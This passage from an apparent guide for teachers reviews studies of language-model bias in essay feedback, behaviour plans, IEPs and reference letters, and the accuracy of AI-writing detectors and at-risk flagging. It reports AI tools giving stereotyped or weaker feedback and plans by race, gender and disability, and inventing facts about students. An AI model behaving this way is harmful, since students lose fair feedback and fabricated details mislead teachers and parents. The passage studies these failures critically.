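| Black | powerful, experience, systemic, great | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% to 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, formal | evidence, reasoning, counterargument | 1.7% to 3.7% |
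| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | evidence, claim, counterargument | 2.4% to 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | data, detail, example | 6.1% to 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, interesting, start | nuanced, structure, strengthen | 5.8% to 10.1% |

The comments differed in subject as well as tone depending on how the student was described. With no description, GPT-4o asked one writer for more specific examples or evidence. For English learners, the models more often corrected spelling and capital letters. For a student with a learning disability, GPT-4o praised the start of an argument and then suggested splitting a sentence into shorter ones. Students described as "unmotivated" got cheerful encouragement, while "motivated" students got requests for more precise wording.

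The comments reflected stereotypes about the writers' race and gender. For a writer described as Black, GPT-4o wrote, "Your personal story is powerful!", and suggested adding more about personal experience. For a writer described as white, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested avoiding the first person and presenting facts, which is nearly the opposite advice for a persuasive essay. In a comment for a female student, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the phrase "girls like us".

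Words tied to English learners became 78% more common when the prompt described the student as an English learner, and words tied to Black students became 180% more common when it described the student as Black. The second percentage is higher because those words were very rare to begin with. Out of every 100 words counted, the first description added about four from its list and the second added about two. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the words on each list for being more common with that description. The percentages therefore measure the size of the shift, but are not separate evidence that it happened.

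The findings on disability, language and motivation carry over to other assignments better than those on race and gender. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, 63% to 72% of the top words matched across topics for descriptions of learning needs and motivation, but only 24% to 38% matched for race and gender. These figures count only exact matches, and many of the remaining words were near-synonyms.

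In a separate check, the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Some of the same vocabulary appeared, especially with names associated with Black Americans, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

All four models are now old. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, noted in June that the study had not covered the newest models available then. Word counts also do not measure learning, and no student revised an essay after reading these comments. A struggling writer might improve more from splitting one long sentence than from being invited to consider counterarguments. But students have fewer chances to learn how to use evidence if their feedback rarely mentions it.

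Tan and colleagues cite research in which human teachers, especially white teachers, also overpraised minority students and held back criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases. A teacher who knows Daniel can at least notice that easy praise bores him, whereas the model has only the word "dyslexia" or "lazy" to work from.

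### Gender in newer models

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 600 student essays that mentioned men or women. In one experiment, the prompt introduced the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. In the other, the prompt contained nothing about the writer, but the researchers swapped gendered words in the essay, changing "he" to "she" and "cowboys" to "cowgirls".

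The researchers compared comments using a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how much their meanings differ. The researchers then checked whether the distances were larger than random shuffling would produce.

Telling the model the writer's gender changed the comments of GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The effect ranged from small for GPT-5 mini (a Cohen's d of about 0.2) to very large for Llama (about 1.1). The study found no effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models. Changing male words to female words inside the essay shifted the comments of all six models, with effects between 0.26 and 0.35, but the reverse change made no clear difference. The study used a different set of 300 essays for each direction, so the contrast may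 come from the essays rather than from how the models treat gender.

A distance does not show which comment is better. In the examples that Du and colleagues print, GPT-4o mini phrased advice to boys as options ("You could…") and gave girls more direct instructions, such as to avoid overly complex sentences. The difference is much smaller in the counts. Expressions that leave the choice to the student appeared 28.0 times per 100 words for boys and 27.1 for girls, and were least frequent for Alex, the student of unstated gender, at 25.5. The large effects in Llama are good evidence that some models react to gender, but the study is weak evidence that girls generally get more controlling feedback.

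### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

A behaviour intervention plan matters more than a comment, because staff may follow it for months. In August 2025 Common Sense Media published a test of two tools that suggest such plans, MagicSchool's Behavior Intervention Suggestions and a Gemini shortcut in Google Classroom. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the researchers wrote one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with white-coded names (names that Americans tend to associate with white families) and 50 times with Black-coded names. Half the names in each set were male and half were female.

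Gemini's plan for Annie recommended consistent, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. Its plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement of desired behaviour. Its plan for Kareem advised defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) reports that answers for Black-coded names were also shorter and less helpful overall.

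Google turned off the shortcut for further testing after Chalkbeat asked about the findings. Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce them. MagicSchool added that it tells users not to enter students' names and that it was working with the nonprofit on better ways to detect bias.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Neither the press release nor the web version of Common Sense Media's assessment reports how often each kind of measure appeared or tests whether chance could explain the difference. Common Sense Media says its general method is to identify recurring patterns and illustrate them with examples. But a model writes a different plan on every run, even for the same name, so three quoted plans show little. A second plan for Annie might also have called for "immediate" responses. It is also debatable whether an immediate response to aggression is punitive.

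Chalkbeat does not specify whether each tool got 100 runs or the 100 runs were split between the two tools. Even with 50 plans for each set of names, only 25 were for Black-coded female names. If a measure appeared in 40% of those 25 plans, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points.

The companies' replies are no stronger, since neither included data and both companies had a product to defend. The results of Tan and colleagues could explain why the two sides disagree. If names have real but small and noisy effects, one team could see a pattern that another misses. Common Sense Media's test is a good reason to keep names out of such prompts, but it does not show how biased either tool was.

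Removing a shortcut also does not stop a teacher from typing the same request into Gemini. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, in tests published that January, the school version still drafted removal notices, final warnings, stay-away notices and a notice moving a student out of the public school system. Gemini did not indicate when it lacked facts such a document needs.

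### Why one teacher cannot see the pattern

Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, recalls in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that he at first thought the plans for students with Black-coded names were "pretty good". He noticed the differences only when he compared one whole set of plans with the other.

Suppose a tool includes a punitive step, such as sending the student out of the room, in 30% of plans for one group and 50% for another. The number of plans per group that a reliable test needs is

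n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 plans per group. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 plans per group, the chance is a little over half, so a company could faithfully repeat a test of that size and still miss a real bias.

A teacher reads one student's plan. If it includes sending the student out, she learns almost nothing about bias, because the tool also recommends this step in 30% of plans for the other group.

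Trying a second name hardly helps the teacher detect bias. Suppose she runs the prompt once with a name from each group. In half of these trials, both plans will include the step or neither will. In 35%, only the disadvantaged student's plan will include it, and in 15%, only the other student's will, which would suggest the opposite bias. Even a fair tool that included the step in 30% of all plans would produce plans that differ on it in 42% of trials.

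A vendor or district can run a proper test in an afternoon, because the software writes the plans. The testers should decide which measures count as punitive before the first run. Someone who can't see the names should then count the punitive measures in each plan. The testers should also compare plans for two names from the same group, as with scores.

### IEPs written with AI

An IEP describes what a student with a disability can do now, sets measurable goals for the year and lists the services and accommodations the school must provide. Fifteen percent of special education teachers had used AI to write an entire IEP or 504 plan, up from 8% the year before. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that 31% used it to find trends in a student's progress, 30% to summarize plans and 28% to help choose accommodations. Of 336 parents whose child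 had an IEP or 504 plan, 64% thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in developing it.

The paperwork is a burden. Michigan Public (2026) describes a special education teacher in California who used to take about 45 minutes to write three or four goals for one student, leafing through a thick binder to match each goal to a state standard. With 20 students, that is 15 hours for the goals alone. A teacher quoted by Edutopia says help with paperwork lets her concentrate on building relationships with her students.

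MagicSchool and Playground IEP can both turn a short description of a student into a plan within seconds. Mian and Obinna (2025) tested demonstration versions of both tools in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*. When a prompt mentioned only that a student was autistic, MagicSchool added social difficulties, sensory problems and trouble with transitions. These are common in autism, but nobody had observed them in this student. When a prompt left out essential facts, Playground IEP filled them in, for example by assuming that the student was in fifth grade. Its behaviour plan for another student described the child as "hypothetical".

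The tools never gave the same answer twice. For a 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one version of the plan offered a quiet space for prayer. Another left out the section on religious needs and assigned the student to a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. A school that adopted the first draft would get one of these plans by chance.

This randomness also weakens one of the study's findings. MagicSchool credited an autistic boy with strengths in technology and science, but not a girl with an otherwise identical description. Mian and Obinna interpret this as gender bias, but their summary gives no counts, and two runs for the same boy might have differed just as much. The finding about invented details is more convincing, because a single example is enough to show that a tool makes things up.

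The target in nearly all the plans was for the student to perform a skill correctly 80% of the time. That is too easy for a student who already manages 75%, and perhaps out of reach for one who manages 20%. It is also dangerous for a skill like looking before crossing a road.

Teachers relied on stock phrases long before AI. According to Educating All Learners Alliance's *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI*, most districts use software that makes staff choose from a list of general responses. Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 IEPs written before chatbots became common. She told Blad that she can often tell when one teacher wrote several of them, because they repeat the same language and goals.

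Two studies found that AI-assisted goals compare well with those teachers write alone. In one, by Coleman and Danielle Waterfield, experienced special educators rated goals written with and without ChatGPT, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In the other, from 2024, teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT wrote higher-rated goals than teachers who had received none, though the advice may have helped as much as the software did. The raters in the first study judged criteria such as whether teachers could use a goal in different classes, which shows whether the goal is well written but not whether it suits a particular child.

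The favourable studies and the Georgetown test differ mainly in what the teacher contributed. A model can help to phrase a sound goal when it has the student's test results and a teacher edits the draft. If the teacher provides just one sentence about a diagnosis, the model can only produce a plan for a typical student with that diagnosis, however professional the document looks.

That difference also matters legally, because US law requires every IEP to be individual. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) describes a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that teachers who use AI may violate this requirement. According to a report covered by GovTech, a plan copied in full from a tool, with little information about the student, is unlikely to meet it. Georgia's state guidance is that educators should not use AI for IEPs at all.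 GovTech's *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?* (2025) gives note-taking and translation during IEP meetings as examples of less risky support.

### Report cards and reference letters

School reports are among the most common texts about students that teachers write with AI, but there seems to be no study of them comparable to the one on essay feedback. The tools are easy to find. *AI Report Card Comments* (2026), a product comparison, lists free generators from Khanmigo and the tutoring company Varsity Tutors, whose generator does not require an account.

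The likely problem is that a report comment has to fill a space. Suppose a primary teacher enters the notes "chatty, good at fractions, reading log often missing", and the tool returns this (the example is invented):

> Amira is a lively member of the class who enjoys sharing her ideas. She has a secure understanding of fractions. She should now read more regularly at home.

The sentence about fractions matches the notes, apart from the word "secure". The first sentence describes talking during lessons as contributing to them. The last one equates a missing log with not reading, although Amira may read every night and forget to get the log signed. Her parents will read all three sentences as the teacher's own observations. The comment would also fit half the class, when it should tell parents about one child.

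People have worried about gendered wording in reference letters for longer than in other kinds of school writing. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model", on gender bias in letters written by language models. "Warm" is a compliment, but a reader comparing the two letters may conclude that Joseph is the leader. The models of 2023 are obsolete, and there seems to be no published test of letters written by the models of late 2026.

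Tests on related tasks suggest the pattern lasted beyond 2023. Du and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-4o analysed students' contributions to group work. Given identical contributions, it tended to present male students as leaders who take charge and female students as leaders who look after the group. This is a reason for caution with letters, but a model that describes group work this way might still write a fair reference, especially if the teacher supplies the achievements.

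Teachers can reduce the risk by describing actions instead of character. "She organized rehearsals for 25 students and replaced the lighting plan when the equipment failed" leaves less room for stereotypes than "she is dedicated and caring", and is more useful to a university. A teacher can then reread the letter with the pronouns swapped and reconsider any praise that sounds odd. This can catch a careless phrase in one letter, though it won't reveal a statistical pattern across many letters.

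### Whether to tell the tool who the student is

Good teachers adapt what they write to the student. A slow reader may not finish a long comment, and a discouraged student may need to hear what went well first. Many educators also think students are more engaged when teachers acknowledge their cultures. Tan and colleagues suggest that adapting feedback may be better than ignoring who the student is, but they object to adaptation that nobody has chosen or can inspect.

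The argument against giving the tool a label is that the label carries very little information about the individual student. "English learner" covers both a child who arrived last month and one who writes fluently but confuses two tenses, and the tense errors are already visible in the essay. The label mostly adds an expectation about English learners in general, and in the Stanford study that expectation displaced comments on evidence and reasoning.

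Lower expectations can also add up over time. Torney gives Prothero the example of tools that simplify texts for struggling readers. An easier text can help with one lesson, but a student who gets only easier texts for a year makes no progress towards reading at grade level. Always telling students to write shorter sentences could have a similar effect on their writing.

However, leaving out the label does not make the feedback neutral. When the models were given no description of the student, more than a tenth of the words counted in the Stanford study came from the vocabulary for low achievers, such as "unclear", "proofread" and "avoid". Adding that the student exceeded academic standards cut that share by 40%, and the models more often invited the student to expand an argument. The essays were the same, so the models could evidently write the richer comments about any of them.

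Daniel's teacher can ask for such comments directly, without pretending that he is a top student, and she can replace each label with the need behind it. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, told Sparks that she does this by giving the tool her rubric and a goal for the skill, such as four or five sentences for a student who usually writes one to three. She leaves out motivation because it can change with the topic.

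| Label | What the teacher has seen | What she asks the tool for |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Two of the last five essays stopped after one paragraph | One next step that takes about 15 minutes |
| Dyslexia | He skips long written comments | At most 60 words in short sentences, and nothing about spelling |
| English learner | Articles are often missing; the argument is clear | One comment on articles and two on evidence |
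| Aggressive | Pushed over a desk twice, each time before reading aloud | Ways to practise reading without an audience |

These requests keep the useful part of tailoring. A student with dyslexia still gets a comment written in short sentences he can read, and its advice can still address his argument. Tan and colleagues did not test such instructions, so it is uncertain how reliably models follow them. But a teacher can check whether a comment mentions evidence twice far more easily than whether it reflects a stereotype.

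Even in an IEP, which has to name the disability, the teacher can base each part on the student's own records, so that the model has more than the diagnosis to work from.

### Drafting from observed facts

The procedure below can be used for comments, reports and letters, and for parts of a behaviour plan or IEP if the school allows AI for them. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Write the facts first.** Before opening the tool, the teacher notes what the student did, when, and what happened just before and after. She replaces words like "disruptive" or "caring" with the events that made her think of them. What she may enter depends on the account and on the school's authorization.

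2. **Decide on the main point.** She writes one sentence of her own that states what the text should tell the student, the parents or her colleagues. The tool can help to phrase it, but otherwise its first draft may decide for her.

3. **Specify the content.** For feedback, this means the number of comments, their subjects and their length. For a plan, it means the situation to change. She leaves out the student's name, ethnicity and gender, and adds the name and pronouns afterwards.

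4. **Ask for gaps to stay open.** The prompt tells the tool to write "[ask]" wherever it lacks a fact. Models do not always obey, so she still has to look for invented details.

5. **Request one part at a time.** A special education teacher writing in Closing The Gap's *Using AI to Transform IEP Writing* (2026) gathers the student's data first and then requests each section separately, never a complete IEP. Mian and Obinna suggest that IEP tools should produce bullet points instead of prose, so that a qualified person has to develop each suggestion.

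6. **Match sentences to facts.** She deletes any claim about the student that has no counterpart in her notes, even if it sounds likely.

For the student who pushed over the desk, the prompt might read:

> A middle school student pushed over a desk twice this week, both times within a minute of being asked to read aloud. On three other days the student read silently for 15 minutes without difficulty. Suggest five changes to reading tasks that would allow practice without an audience. For each change, list what I should record to see whether it works. Write [ask] where you need a fact I have not given.

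Common Sense Media's researchers described a similar student to the tools as aggressive and struggling with reading. In the new prompt, the two problems occur around the same time, which suggests that the student wants to avoid reading in front of others. Two incidents do not prove this. The teacher could check by letting the student read to her alone for a week. The specialists who write the full plan would need more observations than hers.

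An IEP goal can also be based on the student's records instead of the standard 80% target. Suppose a student reads 62 words per minute correctly, up from 52 ten weeks ago, and 30 weeks of school remain. If the student keeps gaining one word per minute each week, they would reach 62 + 30 × 1, or 92. If the team expects extra lessons to raise the weekly gain to 1.5, the goal becomes 62 + 30 × 1.5, or 107. The choice between 92 and 107 depends on how much help the school will provide, so the people at the IEP meeting should make it. The AI can then turn the chosen number into a clear goal and suggest how often to measure progress.

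## Flagging students for cheating or for being at risk

Before Daniel's teacher comments on his essay, she may wonder whether he wrote it. Some software estimates whether a text came from an AI model, and other software flags students who may drop out or harm themselves. A false positive is a flag on a student who did not cheat or is not at risk.

In the Ipsos poll, 42% of US teachers had never used AI detection software. Among the 291 who had, 13% relied on it a lot to determine whether work was a student's own, 38% a little and 48% not at all, so about 7% of all teachers relied on it a lot. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a higher estimate of use, from a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly.

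### How detectors work

A detector can use a language model's next-token probabilities to measure how predictable the wording of a finished essay is. The usual measure is perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gives to the n tokens the writer actually used, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

AI text tends to have low perplexity, meaning its tokens are easy to predict, because models mostly pick probable tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 have a perplexity of 3.2, while four with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 18. AI text also tends to have low burstiness, meaning its sentences vary little in length and structure. The detector GPTZero relies on both measures, according to the research group Epoch AI. A person who writes plain sentences in common words can also score low. This is the usual explanation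 for false positives among people writing in a second language.

Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. Their developers train a neural network on many human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the network gets wrong and train it further on those. Zero-shot detectors need no such training. They use signals such as the gap between the probabilities that two language models give to the same text, as Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) explain in *Style as a Confound*.

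An AI detector returns a label or a percentage but no source, so Daniel has nothing specific to answer. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the page a student copied from, and the student can dispute the match.

Some teachers paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether it wrote it. The reply is not evidence, because the model has no record of what it generated for other people and just produces a plausible answer. Asking it to judge the style is hardly better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether research abstracts were AI-written. It flagged 47% of originals published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and 65% of the versions that an AI had rewritten. If 10% of a school's essays were AI-written, a flag this unreliable would raise the probability that a flagged essay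 was AI-written from 10% to only 13%. A larger model might do better, but someone would have to test it.

### How many flags fall on honest work

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs a different number, the share of flagged work that is honest. If a is the share of essays that are AI-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

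share of flags on honest work = f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + s × a]

Suppose 10% of the 1,500 essays a school checks are AI-written, and its detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (these figures are invented). The detector flags 120 of the 150 AI-written essays and 27 of the 1,350 honest ones, so 27 of the 147 flagged essays, or 18%, are honest.

| AI-written share | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
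|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 120 | 27 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 120 | About 1 | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 24 | About 29 | 55% |

The last row describes a school where few students cheat. The detector is as good as before, but more than half of its flags are wrong.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each check. If Daniel hands in 40 honest pieces and the errors are independent, a 2% false-positive rate gives a 55% probability of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). At a rate of 0.1%, the probability is 4%.

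A detector's false flags may not be independent, because it can react to a style that a student uses in every essay. In an extreme case, a detector might wrongly flag 40% of the pieces written by one student in twenty and nobody else's. The average rate is still 2%, but 95% of students never get a false flag and the other 5% get about 16 each over 40 pieces. A teacher might take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though both have the same cause.

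Data on admissions essays suggest much less clustering than that. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on applications to an American master's program, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so presumably humans wrote nearly all of that year's essays. Pangram flagged 2.8% of them by its loosest standard, which counts essays labeled as partly AI-written. If its errors were independent, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one flagged, and the actual figure was 11.9%. However, five essays from one application are a limited test, and one detector's errors may cluster more than another's.

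### How accurate current detectors are

Concern about bias dates mainly from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays, but they rarely flagged essays by native speakers. At least one of the seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, a figure that *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) wrongly attributes to a single detector. A teacher who tries one detector after another until one flags an essay is more likely to get a false positive for the same reason.

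The leading commercial detectors now do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, including news, reviews and novel excerpts, and found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long ones. An older open-source detector was unsuitable for serious use, with a false-positive rate as high as 78%, according to a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025). *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on research abstracts.

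| Source | Human writing | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero, strict setting | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | Pangram, "AI" label only | 0.1% or less |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published writers | Pangram, GPTZero | None |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published writers | Originality.ai | 4% |
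| *Large Language Model Turnover* | 5,000 research abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 research abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram, GPTZero | None |
| Park and colleagues | Non-native academic writing, 2018–2022 | 13 publicly available detectors | 0% to 100% |

These results are good evidence that the best detectors seldom flag polished adult writing. They are weaker evidence about a 14-year-old's homework, since none of the tests in the table used school essays. The tests also didn't include Turnitin, the detector used in three of the four university cases below. A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would wrongly flag about 8 of the 1,350 honest essays in the invented school.

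Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. That is encouraging, but applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than most pupils who are still learning it. Turnitin has reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley.

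Of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested, one wrongly flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none, so a teacher who picks an unfamiliar free detector may get one that flags nearly everything. Professional editing by humans raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. Non-native speakers wrote all the manuscripts, so the study cannot show whether native speakers would have fared better.

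There is little evidence on whether AI detectors flag autistic writers more often than others. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 AI detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector is obsolete and the researchers could only guess who was autistic.

Detectors also miss a lot of AI writing. In Epoch AI's tests, they caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages where a model imitated a particular author. In *Large Language Model Turnover*, the detector Pangram missed 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field.

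Light editing with AI is the hardest case for a school. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of existing abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the results and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. The detectors were right that the wording came from AI, but many schools allow such help, and Daniel's IEP might entitle him to a writing tool. The two detectors flagged less than 4% of AI text that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, though Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could still detect text from a different humanizer. Even so, a student who openly uses a permitted tool may be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats and disguises the text.

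A teacher's own suspicion is not a reliable substitute. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers leaned towards AI, GPTZero had classified the essay the same way 68% of the time. In a school where 10% of essays were AI-written, a teacher with similar judgement would be right about roughly one in five of the essays they suspected. The officers also rated the quality of suspected essays lower, even after the researchers accounted for measured quality. A student could lose marks this way without being accused, and so have no chance to respond.

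### Cases in Australia and the United States

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). ACU called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents that the broadcaster ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone.

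The published figures are hard to reconcile. ACU also said that AI was involved in about half of all confirmed breaches. If only 600 of the 6,000 referrals had nothing to do with AI, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Either the documents overstate the referrals or most of the cases that ACU did not dismiss ended without a confirmed breach. The 6,000 figure is not a count of false positives, and ACU would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused.

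Students received little evidence they could contest. A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had rated 84% AI-written asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

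In 2023, ACU's *Key Academic Integrity Policy Update* had already told staff to use the new detector with caution and watch for false positives. It also noted that students would not see the AI indicator. The university dropped the tool in March 2025.

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, wrote an essay in autumn 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support program. His professor gave it a zero and filed a misconduct report that cited a Turnitin score of 100%. The professor also wrote that the essay did not sound like Newby or any college student, according to Newsday, and that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing program. Newby denied using it and submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. Adelphi ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

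Judge Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Her main reason was an email in which the professor said he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged Newby to object again. She also found that Adelphi had ignored the two contrary results and denied Newby an adviser of his choice. The same official had decided both the case and the appeal.

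The ruling establishes that a university must follow its own rules and consider what the student submits. It does not establish that Turnitin was wrong about the essay, and two favourable results from other detectors do not prove that Newby wrote it. Few families could afford the six-figure sum that Newby's family spent on legal costs to contest a workshop.

The University of Minnesota won a comparable dispute without relying on a detector. It expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over an exam he took in August 2024. *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, 2025) notes that the instructions explicitly banned AI. The law firm Steptoe reports that his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. Yang received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, and could present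 evidence and appeal. A federal court dismissed his complaint in October 2025, and *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that a court upheld the expulsion. Differences in style can also mislead, but Yang at least had specific claims to dispute.

An accusation can harm a student even if the university later withdraws it. More than half of the 22 accused students in one study had extremely severe anxiety, according to the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. The study was small, and students who had suffered most may have been more likely to take part.

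### Alerts about dropping out and self-harm

Predictions about students' futures are much older than chatbots. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses test scores, attendance, disciplinary records and other data to estimate whether middle school and early high school students will graduate on time. In 2023 the news site The Markup reported that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

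*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used almost a decade of data and found, more favourably, that the system ranked students accurately by risk. Both findings can be true because most students graduate. If 25% of flagged students and 5% of other students fail to graduate on time, flagged students are at five times the risk, yet three of every four flags are false alarms.

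The system ranked students accurately, but the researchers estimated that it might have raised graduation rates by only a few percent, and they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that Wisconsin could target help just as efficiently using only students' schools and districts, without scoring individuals. In a school where many students drop out, most students need support, so a list of names adds little.

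Self-harm alerts usually come from software that scans what students write on school accounts. In 2025, the Associated Press examined one such product, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents, some of them about matters other than self-harm. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

A teacher can use a general chatbot as a warning system by uploading attendance and marks and asking who is at risk. Anthropic's original launch example for Claude for Teachers involved a similar file. Wisconsin fitted its system to the records of earlier students, so the state could check how often its predictions came true. A chatbot that calls a student "high risk" usually hasn't been fitted this way, and a figure like "70% risk" may not correspond to anything anyone has measured.

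A vendor that offers such a feature should test it on past students whose outcomes are known, and report missed cases and false alarms for each group of students. It should also compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as flagging everyone who misses a tenth of school days. If the model does no better than the rule, the school can use the rule, which teachers can explain and families can check.

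Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a tool checks students often. If a tool read the daily exit tickets of one teacher's 140 students for signs of distress and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the tickets, the teacher would get 126 false alarms over 180 school days.

### Missed cases against false alarms

Whether a flag justifies action depends on what the action is. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

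p > H / (B + H)

If punishing an honest student is 19 times as bad as letting a cheater go, a school needs to be more than 95% sure before it punishes anyone. But a teacher should talk privately with a student who has more than a 5% chance of being in danger, if missing a student in danger is 19 times as bad as having an unnecessary conversation. People will disagree about the exact ratios, but few would use the same threshold for both decisions.

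Suppose ten students in a school of 1,000 are at serious risk of self-harm. A tool flags eight of them and 5% of the other 990, so it flags about 58 students in all, and about 14% of the flags are right. If the school has enough counsellors, it can easily justify a quiet conversation with each of the 58, but not sending police to their homes, because a frightening response does more harm and may teach students to hide what they feel. Staff also have to keep watching the students who weren't flagged, since two of them are at serious risk.

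### From a flag to a decision

A flag for cheating should only start an inquiry. It should not change a mark, go on a student's record or prompt an email home. If a detector flags Daniel's essay, his teacher could take these steps.

1. **Check the rules for the assignment.** If they allowed spelling or translation tools, or his IEP does, the flag may have an innocent explanation. She also checks that the school has approved the detector for student work and that the essay is long enough for it.

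2. **Look for evidence that does not depend on the detector.** She writes down what she finds before returning to the score, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can colour everything she reads afterwards. ACU's staff guidance, *General Academic Integrity matters*, lists signs such as invented quotations and missing references to class discussions.

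3. **Hear Daniel before deciding anything.** She tells him which tool flagged the essay and what else concerns her, and gives him a few days to find notes and drafts. He can bring an adult he trusts. She then asks him to explain his argument and choice of quotations, as she might with any essay.

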